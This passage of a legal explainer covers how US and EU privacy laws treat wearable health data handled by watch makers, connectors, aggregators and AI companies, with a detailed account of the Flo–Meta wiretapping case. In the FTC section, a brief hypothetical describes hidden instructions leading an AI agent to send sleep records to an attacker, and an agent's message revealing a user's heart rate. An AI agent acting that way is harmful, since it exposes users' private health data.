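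The requirement that an app be able to draw data from several sources is also broad, though it excludes a symptom tracker that can only take what the user types. A depression app that can sync with a sleep monitor qualifies even if a particular user never syncs one. The second source doesn't have to supply health data, so a diet app that also reads the phone's calendar qualifies.

In explaining the rule, the FTC said a product must relate "more than tangentially" to health. A shop whose app records a customer's purchase of a pregnancy test therefore isn't a vendor of health records unless it also promotes health features.

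The rule applies only to unsecured data. Data is secure if the company has encrypted it to the federal health department's standards and stores the keys separately. Stealing encrypted sleep records without the keys therefore doesn't trigger the rule, but taking over a running server and reading the records does.

### What counts as authorised

A medication app that promises privacy and then sends its users' prescriptions to an advertising company has committed a breach under the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule, even if no hacker was involved.

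The same app can share data with the company that hosts its servers or processes its payments. The FTC considers this authorised if the app needs the service to work, the contract forbids any other use of the data, and the app clearly tells users about the sharing. Burying it in a long privacy policy isn't enough. The FTC decided not to define authorisation in general, so other cases depend on what the company promised and what its users would reasonably expect.

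A company can also commit a breach without sharing any data. The FTC wrote that a "breach of security" could include using data for a new purpose that the person never authorised. OpenAI narrowed its training promise in November, so if it now trains on health conversations from August, the FTC could argue that users never authorised that use. OpenAI could reply that it published the new terms and lets people opt out. The outcome would be hard to predict because the FTC wrote only that such a use *could* be a breach.

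### Duties, deadlines and penalties

After a breach, a vendor or related entity must notify each affected person and the FTC. It must also notify prominent news outlets in any state where the breach affects at least 500 residents. A service provider notifies the company it works for, since most users wouldn't recognise the provider's name.

A company must notify users without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after it knew or reasonably should have known about the breach. If it is ready to send the notices after 30 days, it can't wait until the sixtieth. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the company must notify the FTC at the same time as users. It can report smaller breaches in a yearly log.

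The notice has to describe the kinds of data involved and what the company is doing to protect people. It normally has to name whoever obtained the data, if the company knows. For example, an app that gave heart rate data to an advertiser would have to name the advertiser.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). In 2021 the FTC said the penalty applies per violation per day, so a company that stays silent for months could in theory owe a very large amount. The GoodRx and Premom settlements were far smaller.

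### What the FTC withdrew in September 2026

Health apps still have to notify their customers after a breach. A CyberScoop headline on 9 September 2026, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, 2026), could easily have led readers to conclude that the duty was gone.

The FTC withdrew *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), a two-page statement of how it interpreted the original 2009 rule. In it, the FTC told app developers that the rule already applied to them and that sharing data without permission was a breach. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two. According to PYMNTS, the two Republican commissioners objected that it expanded the rule without giving the public a chance to comment.

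After receiving about 120 public comments, the FTC amended the rule in 2024 to include the main points of its policy statement. This made those points binding, since a policy statement only explains how an agency intends to apply the law.

The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) withdrew the 2021 statement partly because it was "superseded by rulemaking," citing the 2024 rule in a footnote. That reason makes sense only if the 2024 rule is still in force. The FTC's other reasons were that the statement had brought little benefit and that withdrawing it fits the Trump administration's policy of deregulation.

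CyberScoop updated its article two days later. The new version, *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*, includes an FTC spokesperson's confirmation that the 2024 rule still covers health apps.

It is less certain how strictly the FTC will enforce the rule. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the 2024 amendments and joined a dissent that described them as beyond the FTC's legal authority. But the rescission describes health privacy as a top priority and cites the action the FTC and several states took against the telehealth company Hims & Hers in July 2026.

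### The rule applied to four parties

The FTC's examples don't include AI agents, so the following is a reading of the rule's text, and lawyers could dispute parts of it.

Garmin and Oura are the clearest examples of vendors because their apps track sleep and heart rate, draw on several sources and exist for the user. When they send data to another company's health app, they are also related entities, with the same duties. If a user signs in on Oura's page and agrees to share data with a connector, the transfer is authorised, so Oura doesn't have to notify anyone if the connector later loses the data.

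A hosted connector is probably a related entity, because it reads health information in the watch maker's record. Garmin's approval makes no difference, so Trent's unofficial service is in the same position as one that uses the official sign-in. A service that keeps its own database of users' records, as Marrow does in its paid version, looks more like a vendor. In either case, the operator would have to notify users within 60 days of discovering that an intruder had read their records.

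Stolen tokens may be enough to trigger this duty, since a thief can use them to fetch the records. The rule presumes that anyone with unauthorised access to data has obtained it, unless the company has reliable evidence that they didn't. It also applies to foreign companies that hold data on US residents and doesn't exempt small ones. The rule uses the word "entity" throughout without defining it, so a hobbyist who runs a server without a company might argue that it doesn't apply to individuals.

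Aggregators are harder to classify. McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Amends Health Breach Notification Rule* mentions them as possible service providers, but Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule* points out that a service provider becomes a related entity when it offers its services for its own purposes. An aggregator that passes on sleep data for an app and also studies it to improve its own products would be acting as both. The FTC would look at which activity led to the breach and, if it couldn't tell the two apart, treat the aggregator as a service provider.

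The developer of free software that runs on the user's computer probably has no duties in most situations. The developer of *garmin givemydata*, for example, never receives anyone's records and has no way of knowing if a thief steals a user's laptop, so the 60-day notice period never starts. The FTC also describes vendors as being in the business of offering a health product, which fits a hobbyist poorly.

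A harder case would be a faulty or malicious update that sends users' databases to a stranger. Arguably, the software is a personal health record and its author has offered it. If the author found out, the rule could require them to notify people whose names they don't know. It then allows a substitute notice, such as a prominent post on the home page for 90 days with a toll-free phone number. Few hobbyists have a toll-free number, which suggests that the rule wasn't written with them in mind.

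How the rule treats an AI company depends on how the company gets the data. OpenAI is probably a vendor, because ChatGPT's health feature can draw on Apple Health and medical records, the user chooses what to connect, and OpenAI promotes the feature as a health product. The answer is less clear for a general assistant to which the user has added an outside Garmin connector, because people use the assistant mostly for things unrelated to health. The company behind it may still be a related entity, since it reads health information from Garmin's record. The argument for applying the rule is weakest when the user exports a file and uploads it, because the AI company hasn't read another company's record.

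An AI company can also be a service provider, for example when a coaching app sends its users' workouts to the company's model. In an FTC example, an analytics firm is a related entity when it uses an app's health data for its own research and product improvement. By the same logic, an AI company that trained its models on the coaching app's data would be one too.

It's also unclear when an agent's own mistake is a breach. If hidden instructions make an agent send a month of sleep records to an attacker, the attacker has obtained the data without the user's authorisation, which fits the definition. The message to the running club that mentions the user's rising heart rate is a less clear case. The user didn't mean to share that, but did ask the agent to write to the club and may have approved the message.

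### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry, so it covers many companies that the breach rule misses. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) summarises deception as a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a company running a hosted connector promises to discard Garmin passwords but keeps them, the FTC can act. The period-tracking app Flo Health settled a Section 5 case over broken privacy promises in 2021 without paying a fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. FTC staff also warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their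 terms to use customers' data for training could be unfair or deceptive. But Section 5 offers little protection against a company that makes few promises, because a deception case requires a misleading statement or omission. That protection is especially weak now because, as Privacy + Security Academy notes, Republican commissioners tend to use the unfairness power more sparingly.

### Washington and other states

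Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future health status. Its examples include vital signs, bodily functions, reproductive health, and health information that a company infers from other data, for instance with machine learning. A model's prediction that someone is depressed would therefore count, even if it is wrong, though a step count alone might not.

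A company may collect this data only with the person's consent for a stated purpose, or as far as needed to provide something the person asked for. It may share the data with another company only with separate consent, or as far as needed to provide what the person asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

Of the laws in this section, Washington's comes closest to limiting how much data is exposed. An agent needs only one night of data to tell a user how they slept last night. If the connector fetches six weeks, the company can't easily claim that the rest was necessary to answer the question, so it would need consent, which it could get with a clear request when the user first connects the device.

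To sell the data, a company needs the person's signed authorisation, which must name the buyer, describe the data and expire after a year. People can also have the company delete their data, and it has to pass the request on to the companies it shared the data with.

Washington's My Health My Data Act protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state. It has no minimum company size, so it could cover a small hosted connector. But most of its duties apply to a "legal entity," so it is unclear whether they cover a hobbyist without a company.

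People can sue under the Act through the state's general consumer protection law. They have to show an injury to their business or property, and distress alone doesn't qualify. A runner whose sleep records leaked might find it hard to prove such an injury. The state's attorney general can also enforce the Act.

Nevada's law has similar consent rules, but it covers only data that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. An AI company that stored a customer's resting heart rate without drawing any conclusion about their health might not be covered. Only the state can enforce the law, so individuals can't sue under it.

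Connecticut added consumer health data to its general privacy law in 2023 and requires consent before a company sells it. General privacy laws in other states may protect wearable data less. Virginia's, for example, requires consent to process data that reveals a health diagnosis, and a week of poor sleep data doesn't reveal one. The law also exempts most companies that hold data on fewer than 100,000 Virginians, so it wouldn't cover most hobbyists' connectors.

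### Bills in New York and Congress

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the New York Health Information Privacy Act, in January 2025. It would have required companies to get separate authorisation for most uses of health data that weren't strictly necessary, and to wait at least 24 hours after a person opened an account before requesting it. The delay would have stopped companies from hiding the request among the sign-up screens. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025, objecting that it was too broad and would leave companies unsure what it covered.

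Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, has proposed extending health privacy protections to smartwatches and health apps, but Axios reported in June 2026 that the effort had not gained momentum.

### The case against stricter rules

Business groups made their fullest arguments in comments on the 2024 rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that people expect different things from their doctor's records and from a fitness app they downloaded themselves, and that the law should respect the difference. Advertising groups predicted that apps would share less data with their partners, which would raise the price of services that advertising now pays for. Others thought Congress, rather than the FTC, should settle these questions.

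Some objections came from people who want better privacy. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, supported strong protections for health data but argued that a flood of breach notices would teach people to ignore them. The Health Innovation Alliance wanted the FTC to concentrate on security that prevents breaches. The argument for prevention is strong for wearable data. People can't change two years of sleep records the way they can change a stolen password, so a notice tells them about harm they mostly can't undo.

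The FTC replied that the rule requires only notices, and that companies can avoid the expense by avoiding breaches. It estimated an average cost of $481 for each of the 193,000 companies covered. Most of them would have nothing to report, so a company with a large breach would pay much more.

The law behind the rule lists hospitals and similar institutions, then doctors and other medical services, and finally "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies." Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak argued in their dissent that the last group has to resemble the first two, and that a company with a fitness app doesn't. The majority answered that the first two groups already cover traditional medicine so thoroughly that the third would add nothing under this reading.

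Ferguson and Holyoak also criticized the "more than tangentially" test, which appears in the FTC's explanation but not in the rule. They asked how much cough medicine a petrol station could sell before its loyalty app became a health app. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but it matters little for sleep trackers, which are obviously about health.

The argument about providers matters much more. If a court accepted it, a watch maker would no longer count as a health care provider, and its sleep records might not be health information under the rule. The dissenters agreed that the old rule covered GoodRx, which received prescription data from pharmacies. By that logic, someone who connected hospital records to ChatGPT could still be protected, while someone who connected only a watch might not be. The rule became more vulnerable a month after it was published, when the Supreme Court ruled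 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

The table below shows how the laws probably apply to each party's consumer product. The last column concerns people in Washington.

| Party | HIPAA | Health Breach Notification Rule | Section 5 | Washington's My Health My Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch maker | No | Yes, as a vendor | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted connector | No | Probably, as a related entity, or as a vendor if it keeps records | Yes, if it is a business | Probably, if it is a legal entity |
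| Author of free local software | No | Probably not, unless an update exposes users' data | Doubtful | Probably not, because the author collects nothing |
| AI company | No | Probably for its own health feature and for connected data, doubtful for uploaded files | Yes | Yes |

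## What does European law change?

European Union law doesn't make HIPAA's distinction between a hospital's heart rate reading and a watch's. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects personal data whoever holds it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Christakis notes that the controller doesn't have to work in health care.

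Under the GDPR, a private individual can be a controller, just as Garmin, OpenAI or an aggregator can. A hobbyist who runs a hosted connector without a company might fall outside the US breach rule and Washington's law, but not having a company doesn't exempt them from the GDPR. The GDPR also covers a hobbyist outside Europe if the service targets people in Europe. Advertising to them or taking payment in euros might count as targeting, but merely having a website they can open doesn't.

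A controller that suffers a breach normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must quickly tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The US rule allows up to 60 days. People can also claim compensation for distress, which isn't enough for a lawsuit under Washington's law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, though people still have to prove they suffered it.

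### When sleep or step data counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. The law defines health data as personal data that reveals something about a person's health status. Its preamble includes information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever the source. An overnight heart rate easily fits this description, but a step count is harder to classify.

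In 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded that raw sensor data from apps and devices counts as health data if someone can use it, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health. Those conclusions are also health data, even if they are wrong. As an example of data that doesn't count, the regulators gave the steps an app records during a single walk, if the app can't combine them with anything else about the walker. Later that year the Dutch regulator found that Nike's running app processed health data, because a series of runs gives some indication of a person's fitness.

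That opinion predates the GDPR, but the Court of Justice has since taken a similarly broad view. In 2022 it ruled that data which reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly gets special protection. In 2023 it ruled in a case about Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. In 2024 it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the buyer may want the medicine for someone else.

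None of these cases involved a watch, but they make it hard to argue that months of sleep and heart data are ordinary data. Weeks of step counts linked to a person's age and weight probably aren't ordinary data either. But this broad reading makes companies ask for special consent so often that many people stop reading the requests.

### Explicit consent and its limits

A company that uses health data for coaching generally needs the user's explicit consent. The other exceptions in Article 9, such as treatment by a doctor bound by professional secrecy, don't fit a coaching app. The user has to make a clear statement, for example by ticking a box beside a sentence that describes the use. A pre-ticked box doesn't count, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2019. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

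Article 9 of the GDPR has no equivalent of Washington state's exception for data needed to provide a service the person requested. If someone in Lyon asks a hosted connector to fetch last night's sleep data, the operator still needs their explicit consent.

Consent doesn't remove the GDPR's other limits, such as data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose needs. In Washington, consent would let a connector's operator fetch six weeks of records to answer a question about one night. In Europe, the operator would also have to show that the purpose required all six weeks. A coaching app that looks for trends could show this, but a tool that only reports last night's sleep could not.

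Purpose limitation stops a company from collecting data for one reason and then using it for an incompatible one. If a company promised European users that it wouldn't train on conversations about their sleep data and then changed its terms, as OpenAI did in the United States in November, it would very probably need new explicit consent. A training setting that is on by default would not count as explicit consent.

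The GDPR also bars controllers from keeping personal data longer than the purpose requires, and they must tell people how long they will keep it or how they decide. Most makers of the five AI health products publish no storage period and would have to change this before offering the products in Europe.

### Running a connector on your own records

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity." Someone who runs *garmin givemydata* on their own laptop and looks only at their own records is clearly exempt. The developer is probably not a controller, since the records never reach them.

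Two cases show where the exemption ends. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church who had put details about her colleagues on a web page. She had no commercial purpose, but an unlimited number of people could read the page. The court also treated one of the details, that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time, as health data. In 2014 the court held that the exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath.

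A runner who publishes a dashboard of their own sleep affects nobody else's privacy, but could fall under the GDPR if the dashboard includes a training partner's data. A paid coach who connects an agent to clients' watches could also fall under it, because the GDPR's exemption for personal or household activity does not cover professional or commercial activity.

The exemption also covers only the individual. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies that provide the means for household processing are still bound by the law. When the owner of the laptop asks Claude about their sleep, the owner is exempt, but Anthropic and anyone who runs a hosted connector for other people are not.

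### The Data Act

The GDPR already lets people get copies of their data, but that right works poorly for an app that needs new readings every morning. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users a right to the data their connected products generate. *The New EU Data Act* (2024) lists health and lifestyle equipment among the Act's examples, so the Act covers watches and rings. The user is normally the owner, but according to Mondaq can also be someone with a contractual right to use the product temporarily, or someone who receives a related service such as the app.

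If users can't get the data directly from the product, the company that holds it must provide it on request, free of charge and without undue delay. From 12 September 2026, makers must also design products to give users direct access where this is relevant and technically feasible, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The Irish consumer regulator, the CCPC, tells companies that don't offer direct access to document their reasons.

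Users can also have the maker send the data to another company. The maker may be based anywhere if it sells in the EU, but Taylor Wessing notes that both the user and the recipient must be established in the EU. An aggregator with offices only in London or San Francisco therefore can't rely on the Act.

The Act also excludes companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" under its competition rules for large platforms from receiving data this way. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were among the first six, so the owner of an Oura ring can't use the Act to make Oura send data to Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list, but the Act doesn't oblige an AI company to accept the data that Oura must send.

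The right covers raw data and data that the maker has processed just enough to make it usable. Mondaq reports that it excludes highly enriched data and anything generated before the Act began to apply. Heart rate and movement should therefore qualify, while Garmin's VO2 max estimate probably doesn't. Sleep stages are borderline because the maker's algorithm infers them from movement and heart rate. An athlete who wants five years of history or the maker's own scores has to use the GDPR.

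| Right | Data covered | Timing | Sent straight to another company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | All personal data, including the maker's scores | Normally one month | No |
| GDPR right to portability | Data the person provided, including sensor readings | Normally one month | Yes, where technically feasible |
| Data Act | Raw and lightly processed data since 12 September 2025 | Without undue delay, and continuously where relevant and feasible | Yes, to an eligible company in the EU |

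All three rights are normally free for the user, but under the Data Act a maker can charge the company that receives the data. The price may include a profit, but it has to be reasonable and can't discriminate between similar companies. If the recipient is a small or medium-sized business, the maker can charge no more than the direct cost of providing the data.

Garmin's relaunched programme is therefore not unlawful merely because it charges for apps with many users. But Garmin bases its charges on a developer's number of users, while the Act's limits on charges depend on the size of the business. A five-person coaching company with 20,000 users could argue that it should pay only Garmin's costs.

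### Terra's suit against Garmin

On 26 November 2026, the5krunner reported that Terra, an aggregator, had sued Garmin over access to users' data. According to the site, hundreds of thousands of watch owners had lost their coaching and health apps in September, and European law lets brands charge apps for data.

The relationship had broken down quickly. On 7 September, while Garmin's developer programme was closed to new applicants, Terra was still calling itself Garmin's partner. In *Garmin's Connect Developer Program is paused*, a post on Terra's site, Neeff (2026) promised that Terra would build any new Garmin requirements into its service. She also noted that Garmin's agreement already let Garmin introduce API fees with 30 days' notice and charge for requests above set limits.

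In the same post, Neeff explains that Garmin's approval of a developer and a user's consent to share data are separate steps, and that consent can't make up for a missing approval. This rule matters most for a claim under European law because the Data Act gives the user's request much more weight. If an eligible company asks for the data on the user's behalf, the maker can require reasonable contract terms but has no general right to refuse just because it hasn't approved the company.

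Garmin's ban on passing data to services it hasn't approved is also open to challenge. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* advises companies to amend or remove standard clauses that completely prevent recipients from passing data on. The Act lets a recipient share data with another company under a contract with the user.

Garmin could reasonably reply that its clause allows onward sharing with written approval and binds developers who joined a voluntary programme, not users. The personal key also weakens the claim in *TLS fingerprinting blocks third-party clients*, where a customer accused Garmin of directly violating Articles 4 and 5 of the Act. Article 4 gives users access to their own data, which the key now largely provides. Article 5, which covers sending data to another company, is the better basis for a complaint.

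A ruling is probably a long way off. Users who complain to a regulator instead may also have to wait, because when the CCPC published its guidance, it was still waiting for the Irish legislation that would confirm its powers under the Act.

### When the two laws conflict

The Data Act makes it easier to move data, while the GDPR limits what the recipient can do with it. Where they conflict, the GDPR takes priority. A coaching app may receive a continuous feed from Oura at the user's request, but it still needs explicit consent and can't collect data it has no use for. A&O Shearman notes that under the Data Act, the recipient can generally use the data for the purposes it agrees with the user. It can't use the data for profiling unless the service requires it.

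The Data Act and the GDPR conflict most when the user and the wearer are different people. Suppose a delivery company buys watches and lends them to its drivers. As the owner, the company is a user under the Data Act and can ask for the data. But the heart rates are the drivers' personal data, so the GDPR requires a valid legal basis before the maker hands them over. An employee's consent is usually a weak basis, because a driver may be afraid to refuse. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act (2026), privacy regulators can examine whether a valid basis exists. People with a complaint under both laws don't have to go to two authorities.

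A maker could also cite privacy as an excuse to keep data from competitors. It has a good reason to refuse in the drivers' case, but not when a runner asks it to send her own records to an app she has chosen and given explicit consent.

Makers could avoid much of this by never receiving the data. JD Supra's *European Commission clarifies key concepts of the Data Act in updated FAQs* describes a product that stores its data on the device or sends it to the user's computer, where the maker can't see it. The Act then has no data holder to regulate. With this design, which Oura's ring doesn't use, the user has the complete record and no company has a copy to lose.

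### Why the AI health products skipped Europe

Christakis argues that the five AI health products are absent from Europe because they connect to medical records, watches and apps. He infers this from the law and doesn't quote any company's reasons.

Connecting years of health records means processing health data systematically, which brings in Article 9 of the GDPR. It may also bring in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. The regulation doesn't cover general fitness software, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that reports six hours of sleep. It probably would apply to an agent whose maker promotes it as a way to spot infections from a rising overnight heart rate. Marketing is evidence of the maker's intention, so companies have good reason to state that their products don't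 diagnose anything.

Medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent body's approval before sale. An AI product that needs this approval is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings duties such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. Christakis thinks these products would probably count as high-risk.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The high-risk uses that the Act lists by name now have until 2 December 2027. They include pricing life and health insurance, so the earlier deadline applies to an insurer whose AI calculates premiums from step counts. The high-risk duties therefore don't prevent a launch in 2026, although a company may not want to release a product that it would have to rebuild two years later. Article 9 of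 the GDPR and the medical device rules already apply.

Christakis's case for protecting ordinary health conversations first is especially strong in Europe. Keeping those conversations separate and not using them for training or advertising would bring the companies closer to complying with the GDPR. Instead, the companies offered the protections and the connections as one product, so Europeans got neither.

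European law didn't prevent companies from creating a space labelled "health". A conversation about chest pain is health data wherever it takes place, though a company might worry that the label would amount to admitting that it processes health data on a large scale. The likelier obstacle is commercial, because the protections alone would deprive a company of training data and advertising income without giving it a new feature to sell.

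For the full products, Christakis suggests regulatory sandboxes, which the AI Act already provides for. Companies could offer the products in Europe under a regulator's supervision, with privacy safeguards the regulator can verify.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, sets rules for sharing health records across Europe, and some of them cover wellness apps. Apps don't have to connect to patients' medical records, but from March 2029 a maker that claims its app can do so will have to meet common technical standards, label the app and register it in a public EU database. Users will have to consent, and will choose which kinds of data go into their record. From the same date, makers of wellness apps, except the smallest firms, may have to supply data for research and public policy. Researchers will need a permit, people will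 be able to opt out, and the law bans using the data for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premium. Christakis points out an imbalance, since a private AI company that gathers similar data with its users' consent could draw comparable conclusions about disease and medicines without a permit.

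## What have regulators and courts acted against in health and fitness apps?

The cases that best show how these laws work in practice are about health apps that sent users' data to advertising companies. None involved an AI agent. The record is fullest for the period-tracking app Flo, whose conduct led to an FTC settlement, a jury trial and a 44-page ruling on how the data moved.

### How Flo's data reached Meta

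Flo is an app that predicts a woman's periods and fertile days. Between November 2016 and February 2019, it contained software development kits (SDKs) from Meta (then called Facebook), Google, the analytics company Flurry and others. An SDK is ready-made code that developers build into their own apps. Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the jury that app makers use SDKs much as car makers use parts from a supplier. An analytics SDK counts what people do in an app, and the developer can use the counts to see which features are popular or broken and to target advertising.

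Egelman ran old versions of the Flo app, examined its code and captured the data that left the phone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes his findings. Each new user had to answer a short survey. When she tapped "Next," Flo's code created an event containing a name for the question and a value for the answer. It then called a function in Meta's code, which recorded the event, converted it to Meta's format and sent it to Meta's servers. This took a fraction of a second, and nothing on the screen showed it.

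| What the user did | Event name | Value Meta received |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "I want to get pregnant" | `R_CHOOSE_GOAL` | `GOAL:GET_PREGNANT` |
| Entered the date of her last period | A name for that question | "known" |
| Entered her year of birth | A name for that question | Her age and an age range |
| Opened the calendar after the survey | `SESSION_CYCLE_DAY_FIRST_LAUNCH` | For example, day 16, "after fertility window" |

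From the survey, Meta learned that a user knew the date of her last period, but not the date itself. The app then calculated where she was in her cycle, and Meta received that result too. Anyone who learns that a woman is on day 16 of her cycle on 20 March can work out that her last period began on 5 March.

The SDK also collected phone and advertising identifiers, which Meta could use to match the events to a Facebook profile. It collected them from everyone, including people without a profile. Witnesses testified that Meta used data from its SDK in its advertising algorithms and machine-learning models. Flo also advertised with Meta and used events of this kind to define two of its ad audiences.

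Flo had promised its users otherwise. One version of its privacy policy read, "Third parties will not have access to our survey results." Another excluded information about cycles, pregnancy and symptoms from the data Flo might share.

### The 2021 FTC settlement

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2019 that the period-tracking app Flo was sharing users' data with other companies. The FTC then accused Flo of deceiving its users, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids, and Flo settled in January 2021. The settlement requires Flo to get users' consent before sharing their data and to review its privacy practices, according to SAN's *Federal jury finds Meta illegally farmed data from Flo period-tracker app*. Flo also had to tell affected users what had happened and instruct the companies that received the data to destroy it.

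Flo paid no fine. Two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued that the FTC should also have used the Health Breach Notification Rule, which allows fines. The FTC first used that rule two years later, against GoodRx.

### The verdict against Meta

Erica Frasco, a Flo user, sued Flo Health in January 2021, and the court later combined her case with six others in *Frasco v. Flo Health*. The other plaintiffs also sued Meta, Google and Flurry.

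California's statute on the confidentiality of medical information was little help to Flo's users. During the trial, Judge James Donato told their lawyers that they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" because their evidence didn't show that the users were patients, that Flo was a health care provider or that the data was medical information, as the statute defines those terms. Flo settled before he ruled on the point. HIPAA didn't help the users either because, as *Tracking Periods and Consumer Data* points out, it doesn't cover most health apps.

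The jury considered one claim, under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from the 1960s. Section 632 prohibits using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. The users argued that a woman answering Flo's survey was communicating with the app, and that Meta had recorded the exchange.

Google and Flurry settled before the trial and Flo settled during it, leaving Meta as the only defendant. On 1 August 2025, the jury deliberated for about three hours and unanimously found against Meta. People had sued technology companies over tracking for decades, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* describes this verdict as the first of its kind.

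### Meta's arguments and the judge's answers

Meta asked Donato to overturn the verdict, order a new trial and dissolve or narrow the class of users. He refused in September 2025. Smalley's *Judge rejects Meta attempt to overturn Flo privacy verdict* describes the language of his order as unusually harsh.

Meta argued that it had received only a second-hand report, because the user communicated with Flo, which then sent Meta a separate message. California's courts have held that repeating a conversation afterwards is not eavesdropping. Donato replied that Meta's own code was on the user's phone and captured each answer as the app processed it, and that it didn't matter that the code recorded `GOAL:GET_PREGNANT` instead of the words on the button. He also counted the cycle day that the app calculated, which Egelman had called the other half of the conversation.

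Meta also argued that software is not a "device." Donato answered that California's legislature had written the law with new technology in mind. Even if the law required a physical object, the jury could treat the user's phone as the device.

The dispute over intent is the most important one for other companies. Meta said that Flo chose which events to send and that Meta's terms prohibited developers from sending health data. The law doesn't punish accidental recording. California's supreme court gave the example of a birdwatcher who records bird calls on a game reserve and happens to pick up two poachers talking. But a recording is intentional if the person making it knows to a substantial certainty that it will capture a confidential conversation.

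A Meta privacy manager testified that he knew as early as 2016 of the risk that the SDK would transmit health information. Meta also received the name of every app that sent it data, so it could have cut off health apps. It didn't restrict health data until several months after February 2019. Donato concluded that the jury could give more weight to Meta's conduct than to its terms.

Meta replied that knowing about a risk is different from knowing that developers were actually sending confidential data. Donato rejected this in a few lines, finding that the jury could reasonably infer enough knowledge from the evidence. This is probably Meta's best argument on appeal, because "aware of the risk" sounds weaker than "substantial certainty," but the evidence that Meta could have stopped the data flow and chose not to weakens it.

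Meta argued that users had consented, citing its own privacy policy, which told Facebook users that app developers send it information about "how you use their services." Donato asked whether a reasonable user who read this would think she was agreeing to this collection, and found that the phrase didn't clearly cover her answers to Flo's survey. Meta also suggested that the answers weren't confidential, because users knew Flo was storing them. Donato held that a user can expect an app to keep her answers without expecting an outsider to record them.

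Nor did users have to prove any harm beyond the recording itself, as they would under Washington's health data law.

### The settlements and the unpaid damages

Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry $3.5 million, a total of $59.5 million. All three denied wrongdoing, according to the same court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*. HIPAA Journal reports that Flo will also display a prominent privacy notice on its website.

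The class has about 12 million members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026). If all of them claimed an equal share, each would get less than $5 before lawyers' fees. Only people who filed a claim by October 2026 will receive anything, so the actual payments should be larger.

At a hearing on 29 October 2026, Donato said he would give the settlements final approval. He cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5% and told them they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets," according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

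Meta may owe far more. The wiretapping law provides for $5,000 per violation, and Donato ruled that judges can't decide user by user whether to award it. The users' lawyers estimated that the class suing Meta, which includes only Californians, could have 1.6 million claimants. At one violation each, the damages would be $8 billion. At a hearing on 30 September 2025, Donato signalled that he favoured the users' plan for damages but didn't rule on it that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025).

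Grande (2025) reported in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* that Meta was already preparing to appeal. The 2026 settlement notice told class members only that they would hear later about any money from the verdict. A verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court could read the law more narrowly than Donato did.

Similar suits are continuing. In November 2026 a federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on health care providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

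### GoodRx and Premom

GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs and runs an online medical service. It had promised never to share personal health information with advertisers, but the FTC alleged that it sent Facebook, Google and the advertising company Criteo the names of users' medicines and details of their health conditions, mostly through SDKs and tracking pixels. A pixel is a small piece of code on a web page that reports visitors' actions to another company.

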